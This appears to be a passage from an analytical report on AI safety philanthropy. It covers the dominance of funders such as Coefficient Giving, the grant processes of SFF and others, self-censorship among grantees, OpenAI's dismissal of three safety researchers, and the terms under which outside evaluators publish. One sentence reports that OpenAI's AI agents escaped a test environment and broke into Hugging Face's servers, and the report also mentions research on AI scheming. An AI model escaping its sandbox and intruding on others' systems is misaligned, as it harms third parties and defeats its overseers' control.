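A stronger design would compare applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one, and test how anonymity changes their answers. Investigators would ask both groups to rate the funder's strategy out of 10. They would randomly choose half of each group to answer anonymously and tell the other half, truthfully, that the funder would see their names. Suppose the winners give an average of 5 anonymously and 7 by name, while the losers give 5 and 6. Winning the grant would then have raised withheld criticism from 1 point to 2. The anonymous answers are needed because a grant may also change what people really think of the funder. This design could still underestimate the effect of dependence, since the losers may also be polite if they hope to apply again.

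Testing whether critics are penalised requires a different experiment. In their review, Clark and colleagues propose sending journals manuscripts with identical methods but different results, to see whether editors reject unwelcome findings more often. A funder could agree to a similar test in which its reviewers receive otherwise identical proposals, some from applicants who have publicly criticised its strategy.

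## Who funds AI safety research, and what is known about dissent there?

The grantmaker Coefficient Giving supplied roughly 70 per cent of AI safety philanthropy in 2025, according to the most detailed public tally, and its share for 2026 may be a little over half. Several people in and around the field have said that researchers soften criticism for fear of losing funding. But no public case clearly shows a philanthropic funder cutting someone off for disagreeing with it about the science. The best-documented disputes of 2026 involve AI companies, which employ many safety researchers and can limit what outside evaluators publish.

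### How much do philanthropists give?

Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) compares Coefficient Giving with twelve other funders, including Manifund itself, a platform for small grants. The table shows the bulletin's figures as of 1 November 2026, in millions of dollars, and the totals and shares calculated from them.

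| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 |
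| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | 10 |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 |
| Transformative AI Fund | 1 | 4 |
| **Total** | **566** | **1,852** |
| **Coefficient's share** | **72%** | **54%** |

Manifund warns that many of these numbers are best guesses and that some money appears twice. For example, Coefficient has given $25.6 million over three years to BlueDot Impact, which trains newcomers to the field and now makes grants of its own.

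Coefficient's own figures are uncertain too. Its 2025 total includes $85 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks in general. Without that money, its share would be 67 per cent. The $1 billion for 2026 also covers catastrophic risks in general. If only $700 million of it went to AI safety, Coefficient's share would be 45 per cent. But its public database leaves out some very large AI grants, including one of $160 million.

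The expected fall in Coefficient's share also depends on other funders' money, which may not arrive. By 1 November the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, had not published a list of the AI grants it was finalising in June. The $200 million figure for Longview comes from recruitment material that Longview has since taken down. The July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimated Longview's giving at about $350 million, by doubling the growth in its published total over the first half of the year. If the OpenAI Foundation gave nothing and Longview gave only as much as it did in 2025, Coefficient would still supply 68 per cent.

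A common way to measure concentration is to square each funder's share, add up the squares and divide 1 by the result. This gives the number of equally large funders that would produce the same concentration. That number is 1.8 for 2025 and 3.0 for 2026, even though the table has thirteen rows.

Some of the funders in those rows also share donors. SFF used to distribute only the money of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. In its main 2026 round, Tallinn provided $34 million and Moskovitz provided $29 million, and both also gave to the first round of Lightcone Commons. Applicants whom Coefficient turns down can still get a fresh evaluation from SFF, which had twelve part-time recommenders in the 2026 round, but nearly half of SFF's money now comes from Moskovitz, Coefficient's main donor.

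The table leaves out government programmes and AI companies' spending on safety research, and the companies' spending may be a large part of the total. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in evaluating advanced AI from inside companies, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic's part alone would average at least $200 million a year, the figure expected for Longview in the table. Coefficient dominates philanthropy for AI safety, but its share of all AI safety funding is unknown and must be smaller.

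### Who can ask for a grant?

Coefficient usually finds grantees through its own research rather than through applications. It also runs open calls on particular subjects, and one of its teams accepts general applications for work outside those subjects. Longview, Macroscopic and Astralis also mostly look for grantees themselves, and the OpenAI Foundation offers no way to apply for AI safety funding. The six funders that Manifund lists as taking general applications account for $142 million of the funding expected in 2026, or about 8 per cent.

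This resembles how Warren Weaver chose molecular biologists for the Rockefeller Foundation to fund. It can help a newcomer whom a grantmaker notices. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) describes a $250,000 grant in 2019 to a student side project that grew into MATS, now one of the field's main training programmes. But researchers whom no grantmaker notices never receive a rejection, so nobody can count them or compare their ideas with the ones that were funded.

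SFF makes more of its decisions through individuals. About 40 people, called Speculators, each have roughly $400,000 to $500,000 to give away quickly. In past rounds, more than 95 per cent of the applications SFF evaluated had received one of these quick grants, so an applicant usually needs to persuade a Speculator first.

An unusual proposal is more likely to find support when many judges decide independently. If each of five judges has a 20 per cent chance of backing a proposal, the chance that at least one will back it is 67 per cent. The same is true of a harmful proposal that most judges would refuse, which is the main argument against having many funders who act alone. Judges who share friends and assumptions are also less independent than this calculation requires.

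Organisations in the field sometimes advise on grants to others. In 2026 SFF set up a panel of nine outside organisations, including the Center for AI Safety and FAR AI, and asked them for opinions on 30 to 35 contested proposals. SFF says the panel cannot approve or veto grants, and that its earlier messages wrongly suggested it could.

Coefficient invests in some AI companies as well as making grants, and it says that by default it donates the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation. This is meant to keep its grants on AI policy free of any financial interest in the companies the policies would affect. This practice does not address a grantee's reluctance to criticise Coefficient.

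How much that reluctance matters depends on how easily a grantee could find other money. In early 2025 Benjamin Todd of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours estimated that many AI safety organisations got about 80 per cent of their budgets from Coefficient's main donors. Such an organisation depends on a patron, since to replace that money it would have to raise four times as much as it gets from everyone else. The growth of other funders in 2026 may have made the money easier to replace, at least for organisations whose work those funders like.

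### How large and how closed is the field?

In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, Stephen McAleese estimated that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety, up from 400 in 2022. Of the 1,100, 600 worked on technical research and 500 on subjects such as policy. The field has probably grown since then, and any count depends on who qualifies as a safety researcher.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) uses a much broader definition, based on published papers. Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from 2020 to 2025, drawn from 12 conferences on machine learning, language and the social effects of AI. They searched these for 114 keywords associated with safety and 102 associated with AI ethics, which studies problems such as bias and unfair treatment, then used a language model to check the matches. This left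 6,442 papers with 20,690 authors. Of these authors, 9,634 had written only safety papers, about sixteen times McAleese's count of full-time technical researchers, though many presumably work mainly on something else.

Among people with at least two papers in the collection, Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1 per cent of co-authorship ties joined two safety authors or two ethics authors. Of the ties that involved a safety author, 73.5 per cent were with another safety author, and the equivalent figure for ethics was 68.2 per cent. The overall figure is higher than either because each tie between the groups is counted once in it but is included in both groups' separate figures.

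These three percentages are exactly consistent with a network of only two groups. But 2,328 of the 4,564 repeat authors, just over half, had published work that matched keywords from both lists. Roytburg and Miller therefore seem to have left these authors out of the calculation or assigned each to one side. Leaving them out would make the divide look wider than it is.

The study also reports that a few people connect the two groups. The top 1 per cent of authors, ranked by number of ties, lie on 58 per cent of the shortest routes between safety and ethics researchers. But when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9 per cent. Most of this concentration therefore comes from the general shape of the network, in which some people have many co-authors.

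The separation between safety and ethics is probably real, but it doesn't show how closely safety researchers are connected to one another. The study also leaves out preprints and web forums, where many of the field's discussions take place.

Those forums are central to *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), a study by Ahmed and colleagues of how the field produces and spreads its ideas. It covers four kinds of activity: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. It argues that overlapping groups concerned with effective altruism and threats to human survival have merged into one community, which these activities hold together. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible, and its donors fund much of AI safety. A student might join a reading group, get career advice and take a job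 at an AI company, while still reading the same forums.

This kind of study is good at showing how people come to share assumptions, but it can't show how often the community turns away good work by outsiders, or whether its members would have reached the same views separately.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* gives examples of how people in AI safety choose whom to work with and where to publish. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was hiring for a new team, said it was much easier to take on someone he already knew than to vet a stranger. The AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for specialists, requires new members to earn the trust of existing ones, and its moderators say that working on alignment professionally is not enough. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, asked researchers outside academia why they didn't publish in the usual machine-learning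 venues. A common answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them.

An article in Transformer, a publication about AI, discloses that Coefficient is the publication's main funder. The article also describes staff moving between organisations that fund, evaluate and build AI. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, has hired people from Coefficient, Longview and AI companies. Such moves are natural in a field with few experienced people, but they mean that an evaluator may be judging a former or possible future employer.

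### Do grantees keep quiet?

To show that a funder suppresses dissent, one would need evidence that it penalised someone for their criticism. Most of the public testimony is evidence only that people were afraid.

The best-known account of dissent comes from Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, whose paper *Democratising Risk* (2021) criticised the dominant way of studying threats to human survival. They wrote afterwards that they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over the paper. Some senior scholars had told them privately that researchers who criticised leading figures could lose their funding from effective altruist sources, including Open Philanthropy. Cremer and Kemp said they did not know whether this fear was justified.

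They named themselves and described what others had told them directly, so their account is good evidence that experienced people worried about funders. It is not evidence that a funder had threatened anyone. Some of those who advised against publishing may also have thought the paper was weak, and an author can't easily tell that kind of advice from a warning about money.

In 2023 a group of about ten people published *Doing EA Better*, a long critique of effective altruism. They wrote that many others privately agreed but kept quiet to protect their careers and chances of funding, and that the group stayed anonymous for the same reason. Their anonymity is consistent with real fear, but it also prevents readers from checking whether they had any funding to lose. Readers also can't check how many people privately agreed with them.

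In 2026, an adviser to wealthy donors wrote that he had been in strategy meetings where organisations asked what Coefficient would think of an idea. His account is first-hand, but he did not say that the organisations worked on AI safety, and Coefficient funds many other causes. Asking what a funder will think can also be ordinary planning, as when a company asks what its customers want. He was arguing for more large grantmakers and manages a global health fund himself, a conflict of interest he acknowledged.

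Critics of the field's science have been able to publish. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, compares research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its makers did not intend, with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. The ape researchers read too much into striking anecdotes, and the paper warns that people studying scheming could make the same mistake. In a passage that Transformer quotes, the paper adds that most of the claims come from "a small set of overlapping authors" in a close community that expects very powerful AI soon.

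Summerfield and colleagues worked at the British government's AI Security Institute, so they did not depend on a philanthropist for their salaries. Their frankness, like Simon Flexner's criticism of Weaver's programme, is little evidence of what a small nonprofit would risk by speaking out. Counting who wrote the papers on scheming would be an easy way to test their point about overlapping authors. Roytburg and Miller's network is much broader and can't be used to test it.

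Money may also affect which subjects become popular. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided". This research tries to work out how an AI system produces its answers by examining its internal parts. Hendrycks attributed its popularity to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. He has a stake in the argument because his own organisation has research priorities. Others could reply that the subject attracted money because it looked promising, and the same difficulty arises in the dispute over amyloid and Alzheimer's disease.

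Coefficient has responded to such worries by saying that it does not want to dictate strategy. In the 2025 letter, its chief executive warned against "thinking we have all the answers" and treating grantees almost like subcontractors. He wrote that Coefficient funds a range of approaches and has no single theory of how to make AI go well. Coefficient has also encouraged other donors to enter the field, saying it can usually direct them to opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as its main donors' marginal grants.

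These are statements of intent, and a grantee who fears offending Coefficient may not find them reassuring. Transformer's article is a small piece of evidence in Coefficient's favour, because it criticises the close circle of funders and researchers and names the outlet's own main funder as part of it. But criticising a whole community is safer than criticising a particular grant decision, and an outlet that lost its funding for going too far might have closed before it could report the loss.

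### A funder withdraws support

In one recent case, in October 2026, the funder SFF withdrew its recommendation of a grant to an AI safety researcher, openly saying that it had learned of public statements by him that it found objectionable, disturbing and contrary to its values. He had already received an earlier, faster grant, but the donors would not pay the rest.

This shows that public speech can cost a researcher money, but not that scientific disagreement can. As Manifund reports it, SFF's announcement objected to the statements over values, not research. A funder may reasonably decline to support someone whose public conduct it finds offensive, but it is hard for other grantees to know which conduct would lose them funding.

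The company that runs SFF's grant rounds says it does not want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to recommend money for work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen" public discussion of AI. Few people would object to the rule about violence, but the rule about public discussion is vaguer, and a campaigner who wants AI companies to stop their work could easily break it without meaning to.

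The company's chief executive admitted that the 2026 process had caused confusion and delays, and that some applications its evaluators had recommended did not go ahead. He also said there had been a backlash from some evaluators, so at least some people SFF relied on were willing to object.

### Dissent inside the companies

Researchers who don't want to depend on Coefficient can often work for an AI company. Coefficient complains that it competes for staff with companies that could pay them millions of dollars a year. But an employer has more direct control over what researchers say than a funder does.

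A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers and blog posts for anything that might reflect badly on the company. He said that most comments from outside the research team were about appearances, and that people avoided projects they thought the company would not let them publish. This is a clear description of self-censorship, which surveys of scientists have struggled to measure, but it comes from one person, who remained anonymous because he feared professional retaliation.

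In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October, and the three posted an open letter a week later, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). OpenAI responded publicly on 9 October.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that three safety researchers it had fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company called this a breach of trust and said the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. It did not say what information was involved.

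The researchers deny that they mishandled anything. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, but that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate a July incident in which a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. According to the letter, Balesni had removed sensitive details from the material he shared. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

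Both accounts come from people with a lot at stake, and the public evidence doesn't settle which is right. A company can have a legitimate reason to punish a leak, even to a safety evaluator, but it can also use a confidentiality rule against employees whose work has become inconvenient. An independent reviewer would need to see the messages and find out whether OpenAI had tolerated similar ones from other staff.

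The letter also says that the way OpenAI talked about the dismissals has made former colleagues afraid to speak. This could be true even if OpenAI's account is accurate, since employees who don't know exactly what the three did wrong may avoid anything like it. But the claim comes from the people OpenAI dismissed, and nobody has published a survey of those who remain.

### What can outside evaluators publish?

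An outside evaluator can report problems that employees cannot, if the company lets it see enough and publish what it finds. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff access to its internal systems similar to what employees have. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says METR will publish the results, and that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, but *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that it can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings.

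METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to the report, Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

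METR could still state its main conclusions about risk, and it had the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know that something is missing, which they wouldn't if a funder had quietly asked for changes. But they can't check the evidence themselves, so they have to trust METR's judgement on the central points.

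The terms did leave room for disagreement. On the same day, METR published a *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. This disagreement, though limited, is stronger evidence of independence than a promise not to interfere.

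In November 2026, OpenAI announced similar arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four assess an agreed range of subjects and publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay may give a company time to fix a security flaw before attackers learn of it, but it can also postpone bad news until after a product launch. It therefore matters how long a delay OpenAI can request and whether readers will find out that it requested one.

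Evaluators can also depend on a company for money. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate it but says pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic also acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what evaluators inside a company should see or how they should report it. Paying evaluators from a common fund would stop a company from rewarding a favourable report with another contract, but the company could still refuse to let a critical evaluator back in unless the evaluator had a right of access that the company could not withdraw.

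## Which findings carry over to AI safety?

People who judge AI safety work probably also favour well-known and well-connected researchers, because they usually know who did the work. The link between early and later grants is harder to predict, because it depends largely on whether rejected applicants try again, and AI safety funders find many of their grantees themselves. The field is probably easier for outsiders to enter than an established speciality in the life sciences because it is growing fast, although newcomers may learn from the same few mentors. Nobody seems to have repeated the main studies in AI safety, so these are inferences from how the field works.

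### Grants without applications

In the six-funder replication, early winners received more later grants mainly because they were more likely to apply again. When a foundation looks for grantees itself, the researchers it passes over don't receive a rejection that might discourage them, but they also can't improve their chances by trying again.

A first grant could therefore matter more in AI safety, because it makes a researcher known to the people who decide on the next one. But a grantmaker who follows an organisation for years also sees its failures, and may drop a project that a panel of strangers would have renewed on reputation. Outsiders can't tell which effect is stronger without scores or lists of the people funders considered.

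The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is closer to the funders in those studies, because it takes applications. One of its evaluators complained in *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026) that nobody follows applicants from year to year. A commenter on *Considerations against s-process philanthropy* called this kind of criticism overstated because three to six of the six to twelve evaluators usually return. The new evaluators will probably still judge rejected applicants mostly afresh, which would make an early grant less of an advantage.

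A long application form would strengthen that advantage if it discouraged rejected people from reapplying. The evaluator called SFF's form "exceptionally long and annoying", though a commenter used to NIH applications found it much easier. Lightcone Commons, a platform that Oliver Habryka launched in 2026 for funders who want to share evaluations, requires answers to only four questions, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026). Habryka plans to hold a round every three months, according to his announcement, *Lightcone Commons*. If discouragement is the main reason people rejected early fall behind, short forms and frequent rounds should help them. SFF's staff worry that a shorter form would also bring in careless applications that compete for evaluators' time.

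The Alignment Project, a British programme, could eventually provide a test. Its first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, according to the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The project shortlisted 101 proposals and has announced 60 grantees. If the institute kept its scores, investigators could compare the proposals just above and just below the funding cutoff. With 20 proposals on each side, they would probably miss even a gap as large as the Dutch one, so they would need to pool several rounds.

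### Who judges the work?

An author's name probably influences judges most when they know it and can't easily tell how good the work is. Both conditions hold for much of AI safety. The founders of a planned journal for the field write in *An alignment journal features and policies* that online feedback often lacks deep expert review "for anything but the very most popular work". A well-known researcher's post is more likely to become popular, so fame may bring better criticism as well as more credit. An unknown author's post may be ignored even though nobody has found a mistake in it.

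Grantmakers can't ignore who is applying, because they fund people as well as plans. Some also use personal connections deliberately. The organisers of an earlier grant round explained in *Launching Lightspeed Grants* that they picked about five evaluators partly for their "networks including applicants/references".

A grantmaker who decides alone is more like a journal editor deciding whether to send a paper out for review than like a panel of reviewers. At the *Journal of Human Resources*, co-authors gained far more from editors at that stage than from reviewers. If grantmakers behave like editors, ties may matter more in AI safety than on the NIH's panels. However, NIH reviewers who knew an area well were better at spotting its strong proposals, which is a reason not to exclude everyone with a tie.

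The contrast with academic funding is narrowing. The NSF had fewer staff, so it changed its review process in a December 2025 staff memo, partly to give programme officers more flexibility.

The findings about economics journals carry over less well, since no AI safety journal has comparable power over careers. Training programmes may come closer, because the people who select trainees have some of the influence that editors of the top five journals have in economics. Transformer reports that applications to MATS, which pairs newcomers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years, and that getting in is now nearly as hard as getting into Harvard.

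### Does growth keep the field open?

In the life sciences, outsiders seemed to avoid specialities with a famous leader. AI safety has had less time to form around its leaders. By Stephen McAleese's counts, at least 64 per cent of its 2025 workforce had joined within three years. The field has also become respectable. David Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment research as "very fringe", while Naomi Saphra of Harvard now calls AI safety a "super, super hot topic".

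Growth doesn't guarantee variety, however. In Holman and Bruner's model, a funder's favourite methods spread because newcomers learn from the most productive researchers. The faster a field grows, the faster this can happen. Suppose 100 of the 400 people in AI safety in 2022 used one method, and half of the 700 people the field gained by 2025 learned it from them. The method's share of the field would rise from 25 to 41 per cent without anyone switching methods.

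Lack of access to AI systems may keep more people out of AI safety than the eminence of established researchers does. Azoulay and colleagues expected insiders to do better in fields that rely on expensive shared equipment. Training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips, according to Transformer. Krueger said that many researchers feel they must join a company to study the best models. But some company employees reported having little more access than academics, so researchers may be overestimating this barrier.

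Limited access also makes disputes harder to settle. Joseph Weber's critics could build their own detectors and try his method on their data, but someone who doubts a result about a company's unreleased model may have no way to repeat the experiment.

### What makes dissent easier or harder?

Some people in AI safety criticise funders openly. SFF's staff replied publicly to the evaluator's post with corrections, and a second evaluator from the same round endorsed the post. But at SFF's suggestion, the second evaluator had put off writing about their biggest concern until SFF settled a policy. Another commenter thought a private note might have been better than a post that damaged SFF's reputation. An evaluator also has less to lose by criticising SFF than an organisation that depends on its grants.

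Anonymity also helps by protecting evaluators from disappointed applicants, but it prevents outsiders from checking the evaluators' ties to the winners. Three of the twelve evaluators in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* withheld their names.

Researchers can also look for money and recognition elsewhere. Universities offer recognition from other academics, who don't always share AI safety researchers' opinion of their own field. Some academics who study language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability reinvent existing methods. Companies pay much more than universities. The average doctoral stipend in computer science is about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff, according to Transformer.

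New donors may reduce the influence of existing ones. Mowshowitz expects a lot of new money from people who can sell shares when Anthropic and OpenAI go public. But these donors' fortunes would come from companies that safety research may need to criticise. Mowshowitz adds that wise donors will worry that giving money away could ruin their friendships and honest conversations, a concern that parallels grantees' fear of speaking freely to patrons.

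AI companies already fund outside research. OpenAI provided £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's £27 million, or about 21 per cent. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a fund of more than $10 million set up by AI developers and philanthropic partners. An outside safety researcher may therefore study a company that also funds them.

Selective publication is one danger of this arrangement. A former OpenAI researcher told the publication Transformer that claims about how good AI will be faced "a much, much lower bar" than claims about its downsides. If that is common, the public could be misled even when every published result is sound, as happens in the model of selective sharing based on the tobacco industry.

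Job security is harder to assess. Tenured American psychologists were no bolder than untenured ones, but tenure probably matters more for criticism of funders. A tenured professor who loses a grant usually keeps a salary, while someone at a small nonprofit on one-year grants may lose their job.

### The case for trust and speed

Many people in AI safety think there is too little time for slow review. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he likened to three years in other fields. Careful review doesn't protect anyone if the result is out of date before reviewers finish. Funders also save time by trusting applicants they know, because they can skip much of the vetting. SFF's main round takes five months from deadline to decision, while its quicker grants totaled more than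 $8 million in April and May 2026.

This is a good argument against making everyone wait, but a weaker one against checking at all, because researchers can publish at once and have others test the important claims afterwards. Speed also has a scientific downside on the hardest questions. In Zollman's model, a misleading result does the most harm when everyone hears it straight away.

A related argument favours having one careful funder. If several funders can each act alone, a harmful project needs approval from only the most optimistic one. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. It is a serious worry in AI safety, where a well-meant project might help people build dangerous systems sooner.

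In the table's simple example, funders decide independently. Each has a 10 per cent chance of mistakenly backing a harmful project and a 20 per cent chance of backing a good but unusual one.

| Who must agree | Harmful project gets funded | Unusual good project gets funded |
|---|---|---|
| A single funder | 10% | 20% |
| Any one of five funders | 41% | 67% |
| At least two of five | 8% | 26% |
| At least three of five | 1% | 6% |

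If any one of five funders can approve a project alone, good and bad projects are both more likely to be funded. Requiring two backers funds more good projects and fewer bad ones than relying on a single funder, but requiring three shuts out nearly everything unusual. Real funders are less independent than those in this example, so a second opinion would be less useful. Even an 8 per cent chance of funding might be far too high for a project that could do irreversible damage.

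The adviser to wealthy donors, who wants more large grantmakers, replies that there would probably be fewer than fifteen and that they could compare notes. A lone funder, he argues, has no peer to talk it out of a mistake. The calculation supports him only if comparing notes changes what funders do. Lightcone Commons lets funders read most evaluations before they commit money, but it doesn't let them block one another's grants.

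### Several evaluators, one donor

SFF's rounds are the field's main attempt to spread judgement among more people. Each evaluator estimates how much good additional money would do at each organisation. The donor then decides how much to rely on each evaluator, and software calculates the grants.

In 2025 the twelve evaluators worked in three groups, which disagreed a great deal. One group recommended $1,561,000 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the field's oldest organisations, while another recommended $46,000 and the third nothing. Of the 88 recommendations that SFF lists, 33 had the support of only one group and 9 of all three. So the extra judges seem to have widened the range of work that got money. Some of the disagreement was intentional, because two of the groups had special themes. All the money still came from one funder, Jaan Tallinn.

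The weak point is how little time evaluators have. The critical evaluator wrote that SFF asked them to glance at 150 to 200 applications in an hour, which allows 18 to 24 seconds for each, and thought they had read none in full. SFF replied that evaluators had to form opinions on only 50. Mowshowitz, who has taken part four times, thinks the specific criticisms were valid but still views the process positively. People in a hurry tend to rely on names they know, so a rushed panel could favour famous applicants even if its members hold varied views.

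*Considerations against s-process philanthropy* compares such rounds with ordinary foundations. A foundation can act quickly and privately, and one person can keep track of each grantee. It can also decide that a project should exist and look for someone to run it, as Warren Weaver did. Habryka replies that a foundation's staff share a reputation and so form a "mutual reputation protection alliance" towards the donor, whereas rival evaluators criticise one another.

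Rivals may also compete to tell donors what they want to hear. Lightcone Commons pays evaluators 2 per cent of the money donors give on their advice, so an evaluator who directs $5 million earns $100,000. The fee could attract capable people, but they earn it by persuading donors, whether or not the grants turn out well. The main protection is open debate among evaluators, which depends on their willingness to criticise people they may need to work with in the next round.

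### A journal and a code

The *Alignment Journal* aims to review the field's papers more thoroughly. Its founders plan to pay reviewers roughly $500 to $2,000 per paper and to print a reviewer's summary of the paper, including its weaknesses, beside the author's. They also welcome refutations and failed attempts, according to *The Alignment Journal organization personnel and scope*. Eight senior editors make the scholarly decisions, and a member of a separate advisory board can hear complaints about them.

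Some of its rules would preserve the biases that experiments have found elsewhere. Reviewers will know who wrote each paper, because the founders think hiding names is "hopeless" now that authors post preprints and AI can guess who wrote what. The finance experiment with Vernon Smith's name suggests that this will help famous authors. Researchers can volunteer to review a paper that interests them, which may bring in outsiders but also the authors' friends. Editors will typically accept at most one reviewer whom the author suggested, which is a useful limit. Authors can withdraw an accepted paper if they dislike the published summary, which may tempt reviewers to soften it.

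The journal's first-year funding comes from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, with additional support from SFF, so it gives the field a new evaluator of research but not a new funder. It may also struggle to attract papers. The founder of another journal that pays its reviewers says the hardest part has been persuading authors to risk an unproven journal, according to Times Higher Education's *Can journals that pay peer reviewers succeed?*.

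*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a broader remedy, a code of eight principles for research claims. Researchers would register their plans in advance, report failures, disclose conflicts of interest, and have an independent team try to disprove any major safety claim. The requirements would be stricter when more is at stake. Researchers doing exploratory work would only have to label their guesses, list their uncertainties and disclose conflicts, while claims used to justify releasing an AI system would have to meet nearly all the requirements. Researchers could withhold dangerous details, but a named committee would have to record what they withheld and why.

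Navaie checked ten papers and found that none cited an independent replication, audit or outside attempt to break its central claim. The sample is tiny, and Navaie coded it alone. The measure misses any check that came after publication, when most replications happen. Navaie also audited eight influential papers separately and writes that independent verification scored near zero in every group, but Navaie's own figures show averages of 0.75 to 1 out of 2 in three of the four groups. The evidence suggests that such checks are uncommon, but it doesn't show that they are almost absent.

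The most useful proposal comes from Navaie, who suggests that funders set aside 5 to 10 per cent of their safety research budgets for teams that try to refute prominent claims. For the Alignment Project, that would be about £1.4 million to £2.7 million. The field's ordinary incentives may not reward this work. But if the dominant funder also chose which claims to test, researchers might avoid testing its favourite projects. Navaie's plan to select some claims by lottery would partly solve this.

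Voluntary adoption seems unlikely, because a company that takes on the extra work alone falls behind its rivals. Navaie therefore wants journals, funders and regulators to require it. People also disagree about which parts are worth the effort. In *An alignment journal coming soon*, one of the people behind the journal gives registering plans a low priority, arguing that conceptual work is less prone to selective publication than experimental psychology. That argument is reasonable for a theorem, but less so for a study that tests an AI system in many ways and reports only the striking cases.

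### The findings and their conditions

Every direction in this table is inferred from models or from evidence about other fields. An asterisk marks a condition whose status in AI safety is also inferred.

| Finding | Condition | Met in AI safety? | Likely direction | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early grants lead to later ones | Rejected applicants give up and have few other funders | Partly* | Holds, but its size is unclear | Low |
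| Famous names get kinder judgements | Judges see names and can't easily assess quality | Yes | Holds | Fairly high |
| Judges favour people close to them | Judges have ties to applicants | Yes | Holds, perhaps more strongly where one person decides | Moderate |
| Editors of a few journals influence careers | Jobs depend on those journals | No* | Weaker, though training programmes may play a similar part | Moderate |
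| Eminent leaders deter outsiders | Specialities are settled around a leader | Partly* | Weaker while the field grows | Low |
| Funders shift a field's methods by choosing whom to support | Methods differ, money raises output and newcomers copy grantees | Probably* | Holds | Low to moderate |
| Fast sharing can lead to early agreement on a wrong answer | Researchers are few, data are scarce and the options are close | Sometimes* | Holds for the hardest questions | Low |
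| Experts can settle disputes soundly | Critics can repeat the work | Partly | Harder for companies' unreleased models | Moderate |
| Dependence on a funder leads to self-censorship (untested) | Researchers would struggle to replace the funder | Yes, for many organisations | Probably holds | Low |
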